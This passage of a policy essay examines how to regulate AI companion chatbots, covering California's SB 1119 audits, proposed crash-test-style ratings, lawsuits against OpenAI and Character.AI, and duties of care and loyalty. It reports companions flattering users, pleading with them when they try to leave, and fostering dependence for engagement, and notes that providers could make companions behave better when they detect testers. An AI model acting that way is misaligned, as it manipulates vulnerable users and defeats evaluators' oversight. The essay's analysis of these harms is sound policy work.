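That condition is the law's weakest point. OpenAI's required tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A risk assessment based on those tests would have found no increased risk, so no auditor would have examined the update before people used it.

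The auditor has to report whether the operator adopted suitable policies and followed them. The report must describe the operator's tests of its own safeguards, but the law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the companion. An auditor who only reads documents could therefore approve a company with excellent paperwork and miss that its companion pleads with children in Spanish.

The operator will presumably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with accountants. A related law, AB 1405, is meant to keep auditors honest. It creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and forbids them to seek a job with a company while auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version would also have barred them from working there for a year afterwards. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the passage of AB 1405 appears to bring the second into force. The second version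 omits the first's requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. Dedicated companion apps were on track to earn only about a quarter of that between them in 2025, so a firm that depends on such an app for its revenue will almost certainly be exempt, while OpenAI, Google and Meta won't be. Auditing the large companies makes some sense, since most children who confide in AI use general-purpose chatbots, but the apps that did worst in the experiments on goodbyes will probably avoid the audit.

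The public will see a general description of each operator's safety policy and, within 90 days of an audit, the operator's own "high-level summary" of the results. The attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can demand the complete report for cause, but has to keep it confidential. Operators don't have to publish their risk assessments. By 2028 the attorney general must give consumers a way to file complaints, but doesn't have to publish them.

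Legislators had planned to make much more information public. The table compares the final law with the June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

| Subject | Version of June 25 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year | By 2029, then every two years; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general | Attorney general can request it for cause |
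| Public information | Annual report by the attorney general from 2028 | General summaries by the operators |
| Researchers | Possible access to audit reports under confidentiality agreements; access to anonymized audit data | No provision |
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | One of two options when danger is imminent |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |

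Summaries of SB 1119 that mention yearly audits or an annual public report describe one of the abandoned versions.

OpenAI, which SB 1119 would regulate, helped write an early model for the bill. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. They dropped it after child safety groups criticized both its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature, but SB 1119 builds on the measure's framework, according to the committee's analysis.

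Other businesses lobbied against parts of the bill. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators made changes. A startup group complained of disproportionate costs, a concern that the exemption for smaller companies partly addresses. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on August 17 and August 28, the second three days before the final votes. The versions collected by CalMatters (2026) indicate that the August 17 amendment added a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk and the August 28 amendment removed it.

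The record doesn't show who asked for each cut, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks insisted that the authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards". Most of the limits on companions' conduct survived, but legislators removed most of the provisions that would have let outsiders judge whether companies respect them. The need for some secrecy doesn't explain why researchers lost access to the reports. A detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help people do it, but the June version would have let the attorney general share the reports with researchers only under confidentiality agreements.

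### Crash tests for companions

Goutbeek proposes ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars in Europe. Before it began in 1997, European law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers could hardly compare the safety of different cars. Euro NCAP introduced harder tests and published the results as stars. It can't punish anyone, but after the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car.

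Goutbeek cites a study of real crashes in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones. Euro NCAP's estimate that it helped save 78,000 lives in 20 years is less reliable, because it comes from the programme itself and other things also made roads safer.

A similar body for companions would test products as consumers encounter them and publish scores for flattery, emotional manipulation, crisis handling and performance in different languages. Goutbeek wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to stop providers from blocking the tests and make them display the results, much as fridges carry energy labels. The proposal improves on California's audits by benefiting adults as well as children and by letting everyone read the findings, though the testers would have less access to the provider's records.

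The comparison with cars is weakest when it comes to what buyers want. Car buyers want to survive a crash, so star ratings help them choose. Users of companions often like the traits that testers would mark down. Most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to keep the agreeable chatbot, and someone who loves her companion is unlikely to exchange it for a higher-rated one. Ratings would probably have more influence on parents, schools and app stores than on users.

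The tests would also have to be harder to cheat. A provider can change its companion a week after the test, far more easily than a car maker can redesign a car's frame, so each rating would have to name a version and expire when the provider replaced it. Providers could recognize the testers' accounts and make the companion behave better for them, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' emissions during them. Testers would need accounts that look like ordinary customers' and unpublished questions.

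Goutbeek suggests that a few willing governments could start this without waiting for the EU. Euro NCAP started that way, with the British transport department paying for the first tests before there was a formal organization.

### Fines, inquiries and lawsuits so far

The main enforcement actions so far have relied on older, more general laws rather than the new statutes on companions. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million under privacy law in 2025, more than two years after first ordering the company to stop processing Italians' data.

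In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companions and children. It asked how the companies test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The commission used its power to conduct studies, which lets it force companies to reveal information but doesn't let it fine them. To penalize one of them, it would have to open a separate case.

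On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product.

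OpenAI replied that it has parental controls and other protections for teenagers. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the lawsuits concern the exceptions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that dozens of private suits are pending.

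The eight states are using consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead customers. Unlike most of the new companion laws, it protects adults too. If OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing of serious risks it hadn't disclosed, a state can act without a chatbot statute. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its companion any better.

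None of these suits has produced a judgment yet. The states have some reason for confidence, since Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle similar claims by nearly every state. But that settlement took years of litigation.

### What the Garcia court decided

The most important American ruling on companions came in May 2025, in a case Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She had sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024 in federal court in Orlando, Florida, and the companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim, so Conway's ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

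Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims for product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods. The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. She held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages.

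The distinction between design and expression is useful but hard to apply to companions. A missing age check is a design defect whatever the chatbot writes. A timer that sends a message after three days of silence is a design feature, but the message "I miss you" is expression, and the combination brings a lonely user back. A company's lawyers will attribute the harm to the words, and a family's lawyers will attribute it to the design. With a language model, both may be right, because the design largely determines the words.

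The companies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. But she was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left open whether they could persuade her later.

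In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. The settlement spared the families years of litigation, but it also meant that the evidence was not tested in a public trial. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

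### Free speech and federal power

If courts decide that a companion's output is protected speech, laws against saying particular things will be the most vulnerable. New York's ban on companions expressing opinions to minors would be an obvious one to challenge. Limits on notifications or hours of use should be easier to defend, because they apply whatever the companion says.

Even a duty to assess risks can raise a free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, kept part of another California law on hold because it required online businesses to report on the risk that children might see harmful content. The court thought the state was probably compelling companies to give opinions about speech and to censor it. The risk assessment in SB 1119 covers harm caused by using a companion instead of exposure to harmful content. That difference may be enough to avoid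 the free speech problem, but only a lawsuit will settle the question.

The federal government could also displace state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. The order also exempted child safety laws from those the president wanted Congress to override. This makes protections for children politically safer than protections for adults, and gives state legislators another reason to ignore adults who become dependent on companions.

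A national law would have advantages, because a provider can't easily run a different version of its companion in each state, and a child in Idaho needs protection as much as one in California. But replacing state laws with a weak federal law, or with nothing, would leave nobody able to enforce rules for companions.

### Finding out who is a child

A law that protects only children requires somebody to determine which users are children. SB 1119 relies first on a signal that another Californian law requires the user's phone, computer or app store to provide. The companion's software requests the user's age bracket and receives a reply such as "under 13", without a name or a copy of a passport. If no signal is available, the operator uses a separate method of determining age. The operator can also give every user the protections meant for children, without determining anyone's age.

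The age signal is good for privacy, since a company that stores people's confessions doesn't also need their identity documents. But it is only as accurate as the information someone entered when setting up the device, so a 15-year-old using her mother's old tablet may be identified as 45.

Software that estimates age from behaviour or a photograph mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose a provider has 21 million users, of whom 2.1 million are minors, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will miss 105,000 minors and wrongly treat 945,000 adults as children. Almost a third of the accounts it restricts will belong to adults, who will have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. Setting the software to flag users on weaker evidence would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

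That drawback seems acceptable for a two-hour limit or a missing notification, because the mistake is easy to correct. It is harder to justify when users can correct the mistake only by uploading a passport to a companion app.

### Companions beyond a regulator's reach

SB 1119 applies to anyone who makes a companion available to users in California, wherever the company is. But a state can't easily collect a penalty from a small developer with no office or assets in the United States. It would have more success going through the businesses the developer needs, such as app stores and payment companies. China's measures already require app stores to check that a companion has passed its safety assessment.

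Enforcement that relies on an operator doesn't work for a companion that runs on the user's own computer. Someone with a fairly powerful machine can download an open model, write a persona prompt and disconnect from the internet. There is then no operator to audit, no log for a court to demand and no one to receive a parent's complaint. A regulator can put pressure on the sites that distribute the models, as Australia's regulator does, but it can't recall copies that people already have.

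Strict rules can achieve only so much, because if mainstream companions become too cold or forgetful, some of the most attached users will move to ones that nobody supervises. Most users won't bother, and a rule that protects most people is still worth having. But the risk that some will leave is a reason to concentrate on conduct that users don't want, such as pleading when they try to leave, because removing it gives them no reason to go elsewhere.

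### What happened to the chats when Character.AI failed

Enforcement also depends on the provider still existing. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganize or sell its assets under court supervision. Such a filing pauses most private lawsuits, and people with claims against the company must seek payment from what it has left. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets free of claims as far as the law allows. A buyer could then run the same companions without taking on most of its old liabilities.

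The most sensitive asset was the users' data. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The data included chats about suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists, users' IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company may create such scores to protect vulnerable people, but they can be sold if it goes bankrupt.

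Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the policy nevertheless allowed it to transfer users' data along with the business. American bankruptcy law generally requires the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise it on privacy when a sale of personal data would break the seller's privacy policy. The US Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman, and so did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't insist, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

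The states had also set nine conditions for handling the data, but Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of them. The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. An investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. The bidder's opening offer of $10 million depended on a court order moving the chats without users' further consent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that the deal neither limited what the buyer could do with the data nor required it to honour deletion requests.

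Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.50 for each American account, and it includes the brand, the app and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

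In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says it is transferring the chats so that users can keep their characters and histories, and that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. Excluding minors' data is an improvement, and the states' objections probably helped bring it about. But the company can exclude only the minors it has identified. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025. That gave teenagers a strong reason to claim to be older, and the chats of those who passed as adults will go to the buyer too.

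The company's argument about continuity also has some merit. Replika's users grieved when an update changed their companions, and deleting every chat at Character.AI would cause similar grief to users who want to stay. Others would be horrified to learn that a firm they have never heard of will own what they told a fictional therapist. A court could respect both groups by requiring the company to ask each user for permission to transfer their chats, and to delete the chats of anyone who refuses or doesn't answer within a few months. This would make the business less valuable to a buyer, which is presumably why the first bid depended on not having to ask users.

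The new statutes come too late for these users. SB 1119 will forbid operators to sell children's personal information from companion chats, but only from July 2027, six months after the sale is due to be completed. It does not forbid them to sell adults' information.

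## Would a general duty to the user work better than a list of bans?

A legislature could close the gap in SB 1119 by also banning the sale of adults' chats, and then pass another ban when providers find a new use for them. Fraser and colleagues think that such lists of bans will never be enough, because they deal with separate harms, such as encouraging suicide, and don't address the provider's power over people who depend on it emotionally.

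Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care, which would require providers to act in their users' best interests and take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. They compare the harms to pollution because the provider keeps the income from heavy use while the damage falls on users, families and public services. They also appeal to an old legal principle that those who benefit from the reliance of weaker people, whether adults or children, owe them something in return.

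The duty wouldn't replace specific rules about known dangers. Regulators and companies would write guidance together, but following it wouldn't be enough to prove that a provider had met its duty. Companies will probably resist this part of the proposal most. The UK also set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms, but pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. Fraser and colleagues want to avoid that outcome. They suggest limiting the duty through familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness but leave the details to future work, so nobody can yet say how a court would apply it.

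### Care and loyalty

The proposal combines two duties, and it is possible to meet one while breaching the other. Taking reasonable steps against harm is a duty of care. Acting in someone's best interests is closer to a duty of loyalty, which at a minimum means not putting one's own interests above theirs. A lawyer who handles a client's house sale competently, but secretly owns part of the company buying the house, has met the duty of care but breached the duty of loyalty.

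Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, brought loyalty into the debate about technology companies with the idea of an "information fiduciary", which he introduced in 2014 and developed in a lecture the next year (Balkin 2015). A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must by law serve the person relying on them. Balkin argued that companies like Facebook and Google should owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because users depend on them and can't see what they do with the data. A duty of confidentiality would have given Character.AI's adult users a much stronger objection to the sale of their chats.

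Two other American law professors, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, centre their proposal on loyalty. Writing for the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2020), they describe it as a duty to avoid self-dealing, which the law already places on agents, guardians and company directors. They think the usual approach of publishing a privacy policy and asking for consent has failed. One of their reasons, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, is that users can't compare their experience with anyone else's. Nora, for instance, can't find out whether her companion pleads with her more than it does with other people.

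Courts have been slow to take up the idea. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary, and concluded that the idea was more useful as a model for statutes. Legislators have since applied it to companions. In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, describes a Virginia bill that would stop platforms from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being, and a North Carolina bill that would forbid them to foster emotional dependence, without listing particular features. Bernstein thinks a broad duty could protect adults as well as children by giving providers a reason to redesign their products.

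### A feature that raises both use and dependence

Suppose a provider with a million adult subscribers develops a feature called "Same time tomorrow?" At the end of each evening, the companion proposes a time for the next conversation, and the following day it reminds the user. The provider tries this on 10,000 randomly chosen users for three months and compares them with 10,000 others. Average use rises from 50 to 60 minutes a day, and more people renew their subscriptions. But the share of users who show signs of dependence, such as cancelling plans to talk to the companion, rises from 4% to 5%. With groups this large, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the provider gives the feature to everyone, it can expect about 10,000 more users to show signs of dependence.

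These numbers are invented, but any large provider could run such a test. What the law would then require depends on its form.

| Form of law | What the provider would have to do | What a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| List of bans | Leave the feature out if it is on the list | A record of what the feature does |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to reduce the dependence | Proof that the harm was foreseeable and a reasonable precaution was available; in a user's own lawsuit, also proof that the feature harmed her |
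| Duty of loyalty | Not sacrifice users' interests for the sake of renewals | Proof that the interests conflicted and that the provider favoured its own |

A list of bans probably wouldn't cover the feature. The companion doesn't plead with, threaten or obstruct anyone who wants to leave, and the American lists protect only minors. A legislature could ban companions from proposing future conversations, but that would also stop a language tutor from scheduling the next lesson. China's measures might apply because they include a general ban on inducing dependence, but that provision works more like a duty than a specific ban.

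Under a duty of care, the provider's own test makes the harm foreseeable. The provider wouldn't necessarily have to drop the feature, because users might also benefit from it. But a reasonable provider would look for a safer version, perhaps one that lets users set the appointments themselves or stops the reminders when someone starts cancelling plans. If such a version kept most of the benefit and brought the rate back to 4%, the provider would struggle to justify launching the original.

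A dependent user who sued would have difficulty proving that the feature caused her dependence. After the launch, about 50,000 subscribers would show signs of dependence, and about 40,000 of them would have done so without the feature. Without other evidence, the chance that the feature made the difference in her case would be about one in five, and civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not. Her own records might help, for instance if she had rarely used the app before the appointments began. A regulator wouldn't have this difficulty if the law let it act on the provider's test, which shows harm to the group even though nobody can identify the 10,000 people who became dependent because of the feature.

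Individual claims can succeed, though. In March 2026 a Californian jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. Bernstein sees this as a sign that courts will treat harmful design as a defect rather than as speech. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero, who wants judges to apply product liability law to AI software so that users could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. Failure to warn would be the easier claim to make here, since the provider knew about the dependence and told nobody, but the provider could avoid it just by adding a warning that few people would read.

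A duty of loyalty focuses on the provider's decision. If meeting minutes show that managers read the test results, saw that the safer version would bring in fewer renewals and chose the original for that reason, they put the company's interest first. A court applying traditional fiduciary law can often make a disloyal party hand over its profits even if the victim can't prove a loss. Losing the profits would remove the reason for launching the feature, and Nora wouldn't have to show which of the 50,000 users she was.

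The provider could respond by not measuring dependence. This is a poor defence under a duty of care, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have found out. It might work better under a bill like Virginia's, because it is hard to show that a company put engagement ahead of well-being if it has no figures on well-being. A duty of loyalty therefore needs to come with a duty to test.

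In this example, a duty of loyalty or a duty of care would work better than a list of bans. Loyalty fits the conflict of interest more closely, but care also covers harm that doesn't benefit the provider, such as a badly worded reply to someone in crisis. If the companion had instead threatened to kill itself when Nora said goodbye, a ban would work better than either duty, because the transcript would be enough to decide the case.

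### Can a company be loyal to its users and its shareholders?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue that companies can't deliver the loyalty to users that Balkin proposes. They note that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so the company has little financial reason to put users first. They think that as long as its business depends on collecting data and holding people's attention, a new duty will either be too weak to matter or force the company to change its business.

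Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks these critics misunderstand company law. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, he argues that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, just as a pollution law does. He adds that large financial firms already work this way. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, owes duties to those customers, while its directors owe loyalty to its shareholders. Fiduciary duties often exist precisely because there is a temptation to exploit customers.

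Tuch's reply answers the legal objection, so the directors in the example couldn't tell a court that shareholders had left them no choice but to launch the original feature. His reply is less reassuring on the practical objection, because he accepts that strict duties might force companies to change how they do business and give up some income. He thinks such changes may be desirable, but they could greatly shrink a companion company that earns most of its income from dependent users.

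Some of Khan and Pozen's other objections apply less well to companions. Their *Symposium*, a shorter account of their argument, says that patients have to tell a doctor private things to get good treatment, whereas Facebook could run a communications network without collecting nearly so much data. A companion is more like the doctor, because it can't ask how Nora's job interview went if it has no record of the interview. Many companions also charge their users directly, but that doesn't remove the conflict, since "Same time tomorrow?" brings in more money from the people it harms.

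Their political worry is harder to answer. They fear that legislators will declare companies loyal, consider the problem solved and lose interest in reforms that would reduce the companies' power. A duty without a regulator could easily have that effect. The provider would announce that it puts users first while still deciding what to measure and who sees the results.

### Testing companions as if they were medicines

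Bernstein prefers to treat companions as a public health problem. She describes three layers of harm: missing safeguards, addictive design, and the loss of social skills when a companion takes the place of people. Most laws address the first layer. Just as drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, she would require companion companies to show before launch that their safeguards work and that the product doesn't foster excessive use or displace human relationships.

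American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would have them look at its effects instead. Providers would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with their companions. She points out that companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes.

Safety testing makes sense in principle, but testing a companion's effects on relationships would be difficult. A simple trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. A large company could afford one such trial, but it would need another for every major update. According to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), American approval takes about nine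 years for drugs and seven for medical devices. A regulator would need a much faster process for companions, such as a release to a limited number of users with compulsory reporting.

Bernstein considers recalls more urgent than approval because many companions are already on sale. She notes that car makers and drug companies usually recall products voluntarily, because they know the authorities can force them to. No American agency has this power over companions. If one did, a provider could make its companion less clingy without fearing it would lose users to a clingier rival, because the rival would have to meet the same minimum standard.

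Recalling a companion could mean updating its software, as car makers now do to repair connected vehicles remotely. But many users grieved when Luka removed a feature from Replika this way. Bernstein recognizes that such changes distress people and takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. The distress is also a reason to give existing users notice, as Lange's principle of continuity requires, unless the danger is immediate.

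Bernstein also argues that bills described as bans for minors are really recalls, because a company could bring back a safer product. This is only partly convincing. A recall usually requires the manufacturer to fix a defect, but the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would treat companionship itself as the defect by keeping minors away from companions that simulate human relationships. A provider could still offer minors a chatbot that doesn't simulate a relationship, but not a companion that had passed a safety test.

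The comparison with public health can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bernstein cites the US Surgeon General's finding that lacking social connection affects health about as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That shows why loneliness matters, but trials so far haven't shown that moderate use of a companion makes most adults lonelier. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objects that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots vary widely. This is a good argument against treating every companion as harmful, and a fairly good one for testing them individually.

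At a Brookings Institution discussion of her proposal in May 2026, Bernstein said she preferred recalls to a duty of loyalty because such a duty leaves a harmful product on the market. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that companies might owe users a fiduciary duty because they know so much more than users do. She also warned that suing companies is difficult, partly because they state in advance that their chatbots don't give medical or psychological advice. But when the moderator asked for the one measure they would impose the next morning, Bernstein and Gerke both chose a ban on companions for minors, and the third panellist, Darrell West, chose age checks and an age limit (Brookings, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue*, 2026).

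### The case against a general duty

None of those three answers would affect adults, and some people think the law should leave adults alone. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *AI Companions and the Law* says people don't want the government to tell them whom or how to love. Nora may know exactly what her companion is and still prefer it to the company available to her. Other people are free to spend their evenings on hobbies their relatives consider a waste of time.

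This is a strong argument against limiting Nora's hours. It also counts against part of the proposal by Fraser and colleagues, because a provider with a legal duty to act in her best interests might decide that she has talked enough for one night. The argument is much weaker against a duty of loyalty, which restricts what the company may do for its own benefit and leaves her free to talk as long as she likes. The same speaker concludes that some intervention is needed, because companies' incentives alone won't make the products safer.

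According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Columbia family law scholar Clare Huntington argues that AI companionship is a new kind of relationship and that regulation should start from this. Family law is a useful comparison because it lets adults choose their partners but still protects them from abuse and gives them a way to leave.

ITIF argues against general duties on practical grounds. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) calls North Carolina's duty of loyalty vague and notes that no case law defines it. ITIF expects companies to protect themselves by restricting far more than they need to, which might cut users off from helpful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. Its 2026 report adds that vague duties would lead to expensive, frivolous lawsuits.

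That fear is reasonable, since a company that doesn't know what a court will expect may withdraw its companions, as some did in China. Some people would then lose real comfort, often when their friends are asleep. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) says that young people also use companions to practise social skills and seek advice, although most see them as tools rather than friends. According to ITIF, shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. Those shortages don't show that an ordinary companion is an adequate substitute for a professional, and ITIF itself wants clear standards for chatbots that offer professional services.

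Vagueness is a drawback of a general duty, but it doesn't rule one out. Doctors and drivers have long had a duty to take reasonable care, and courts have gradually worked out what it means. The early years would be the most expensive, because the first companies sued would pay for the court cases that clarify the duty for everyone else. Guidance with worked examples, such as the one about appointments, would reduce those costs.

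ITIF prefers narrow measures. It recommends disclosure of paid content in replies, protocols for responding to children who mention suicide, and an optional device setting that identifies the user to apps as a child. It also wants parental controls that are easy to find and use, including limits on time, rewards and flattering language, so that one family could switch off a feature that another finds useful. But these controls would do very little for Nora, who is an adult.

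ITIF also rejects laws against sycophancy, partly because studies show that people prefer agreeable chatbots. But the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that flattery is good for users.

### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. ITIF says that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for effective rules on children's safety. It criticizes rewards that manipulate children into spending more time or money, such as a companion that becomes "sad" or distant when a user fails to log in every day. Bernstein and Fraser and colleagues object to the same kind of design. They would hold the provider responsible for it, while ITIF would require the provider to let parents turn it off.

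Neither side expects much from telling people they are talking to a machine. In 2025 ITIF counted clear disclosures among the more reasonable measures, but by August 2026 it was calling warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective. West told the Brookings audience that transparency alone wouldn't solve the problem. Fraser and colleagues support notices only as a measure that is cheap to implement and may help some users.

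ITIF and Bernstein also want to exempt ordinary customer service chatbots. ITIF opposes bans for minors, while Fraser and colleagues accept age limits, but both worry about people losing a companion they have come to rely on. Fraser and colleagues want providers to introduce any restriction gradually and with adequate notice.

Their main disagreement about children is whether parents or the state should decide. Parental controls don't apply to adults, so the law must either leave the provider free to exploit their attachment or give it a duty not to. ITIF's objections to a vague duty are good reasons to define disloyalty narrowly. A law could forbid a provider to launch or keep a feature mainly to earn more from users when its own tests show that the feature is bad for them. Under such a law, Nora could still talk to her companion every evening, and the provider could still charge her for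 it.
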